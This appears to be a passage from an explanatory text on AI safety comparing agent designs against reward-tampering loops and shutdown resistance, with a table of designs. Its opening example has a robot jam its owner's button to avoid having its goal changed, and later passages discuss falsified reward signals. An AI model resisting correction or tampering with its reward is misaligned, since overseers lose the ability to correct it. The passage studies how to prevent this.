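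An outside party can interrupt the loop whether or not the agent has doubts, but only if the agent doesn't block the interruption. Suppose the dustbin robot values its loop at 100 points. Its owner can press a button that changes its goal to keeping the floor clean, and its behavior after that would be worth only 10 points by its present goal. The robot would lose 5 points by jamming the button. If it takes the change of goal into account, it values jamming at 95 points and leaving the button alone at 10, so it jams the button.

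Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2016 that an agent should ignore how an interruption would affect its later behavior. With this design, the robot calculates 95 for jamming the button and 100 for not jamming it, so it leaves the button alone. When the owner presses the button, the robot's new goal gives it a reason to leave the loop.

Making a robot indifferent to its shutdown button is a fragile solution, because a robot with no reason to disable the button also has no reason to keep it working. An ordinary reward-maximiser does have a reason to disable it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives this as part of the reason engineers have found it difficult to build a reliable shutdown button. Someone also has to notice the loop before pressing the button.

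Everitt and colleagues suggest combining doubt with indifference. The agent is unsure of its goal and learns it from people, but it ignores the possibility that they might change how it learns. If its learning goes wrong, people can freeze its goal at the current version, and the agent has no reason to stop them.

### Which loops each design addresses

| Design | Repeated acts | Falsified signal | Rewritten goal |
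|---|---|---|---|
| Present reward function | No | No | Removes the incentive |
| Goal over a model of the world | No, if the goal rewards repetition | Removes the incentive, if the goal points to the right thing | Removes the incentive, if the agent foresees the effects |
| Value reinforcement learning | No, if people reward each repeat | Removes the incentive in the one-step case | Not covered |
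| Decoupled approval | Yes, if the supervisor disapproves | Yes, if tampering raises all scores equally | Not tested |
| Short horizon with approval | Yes, if the overseer disapproves | Only if tampering takes several steps to pay | Only if the change takes several steps to pay |
| Reward for knowledge | While there is more to learn elsewhere | Often, but noise can trap the agent | Not if the new goal drops the reward |
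| Doubt about the goal | Yes, if a correction reaches the agent | Yes, with evidence the fault can't distort | Not if the new goal removes the doubt |
| Outside interruption | Yes, if someone notices | Yes, if someone notices | Yes, if the rewrite leaves the button working |

Everitt and colleagues propose combining a goal over a model of the world, which guards against false inputs, with judging by the present reward function, which guards against edits to that function. A cleaning robot that used both could still empty its dustbin all day if its goal were to clean as many times as possible, because neither design corrects a badly chosen goal. Potential-based shaping would not help either, since it leaves the best policy unchanged. Stopping the loop requires a different goal, or a person whose judgement of the work affects what the robot does next.
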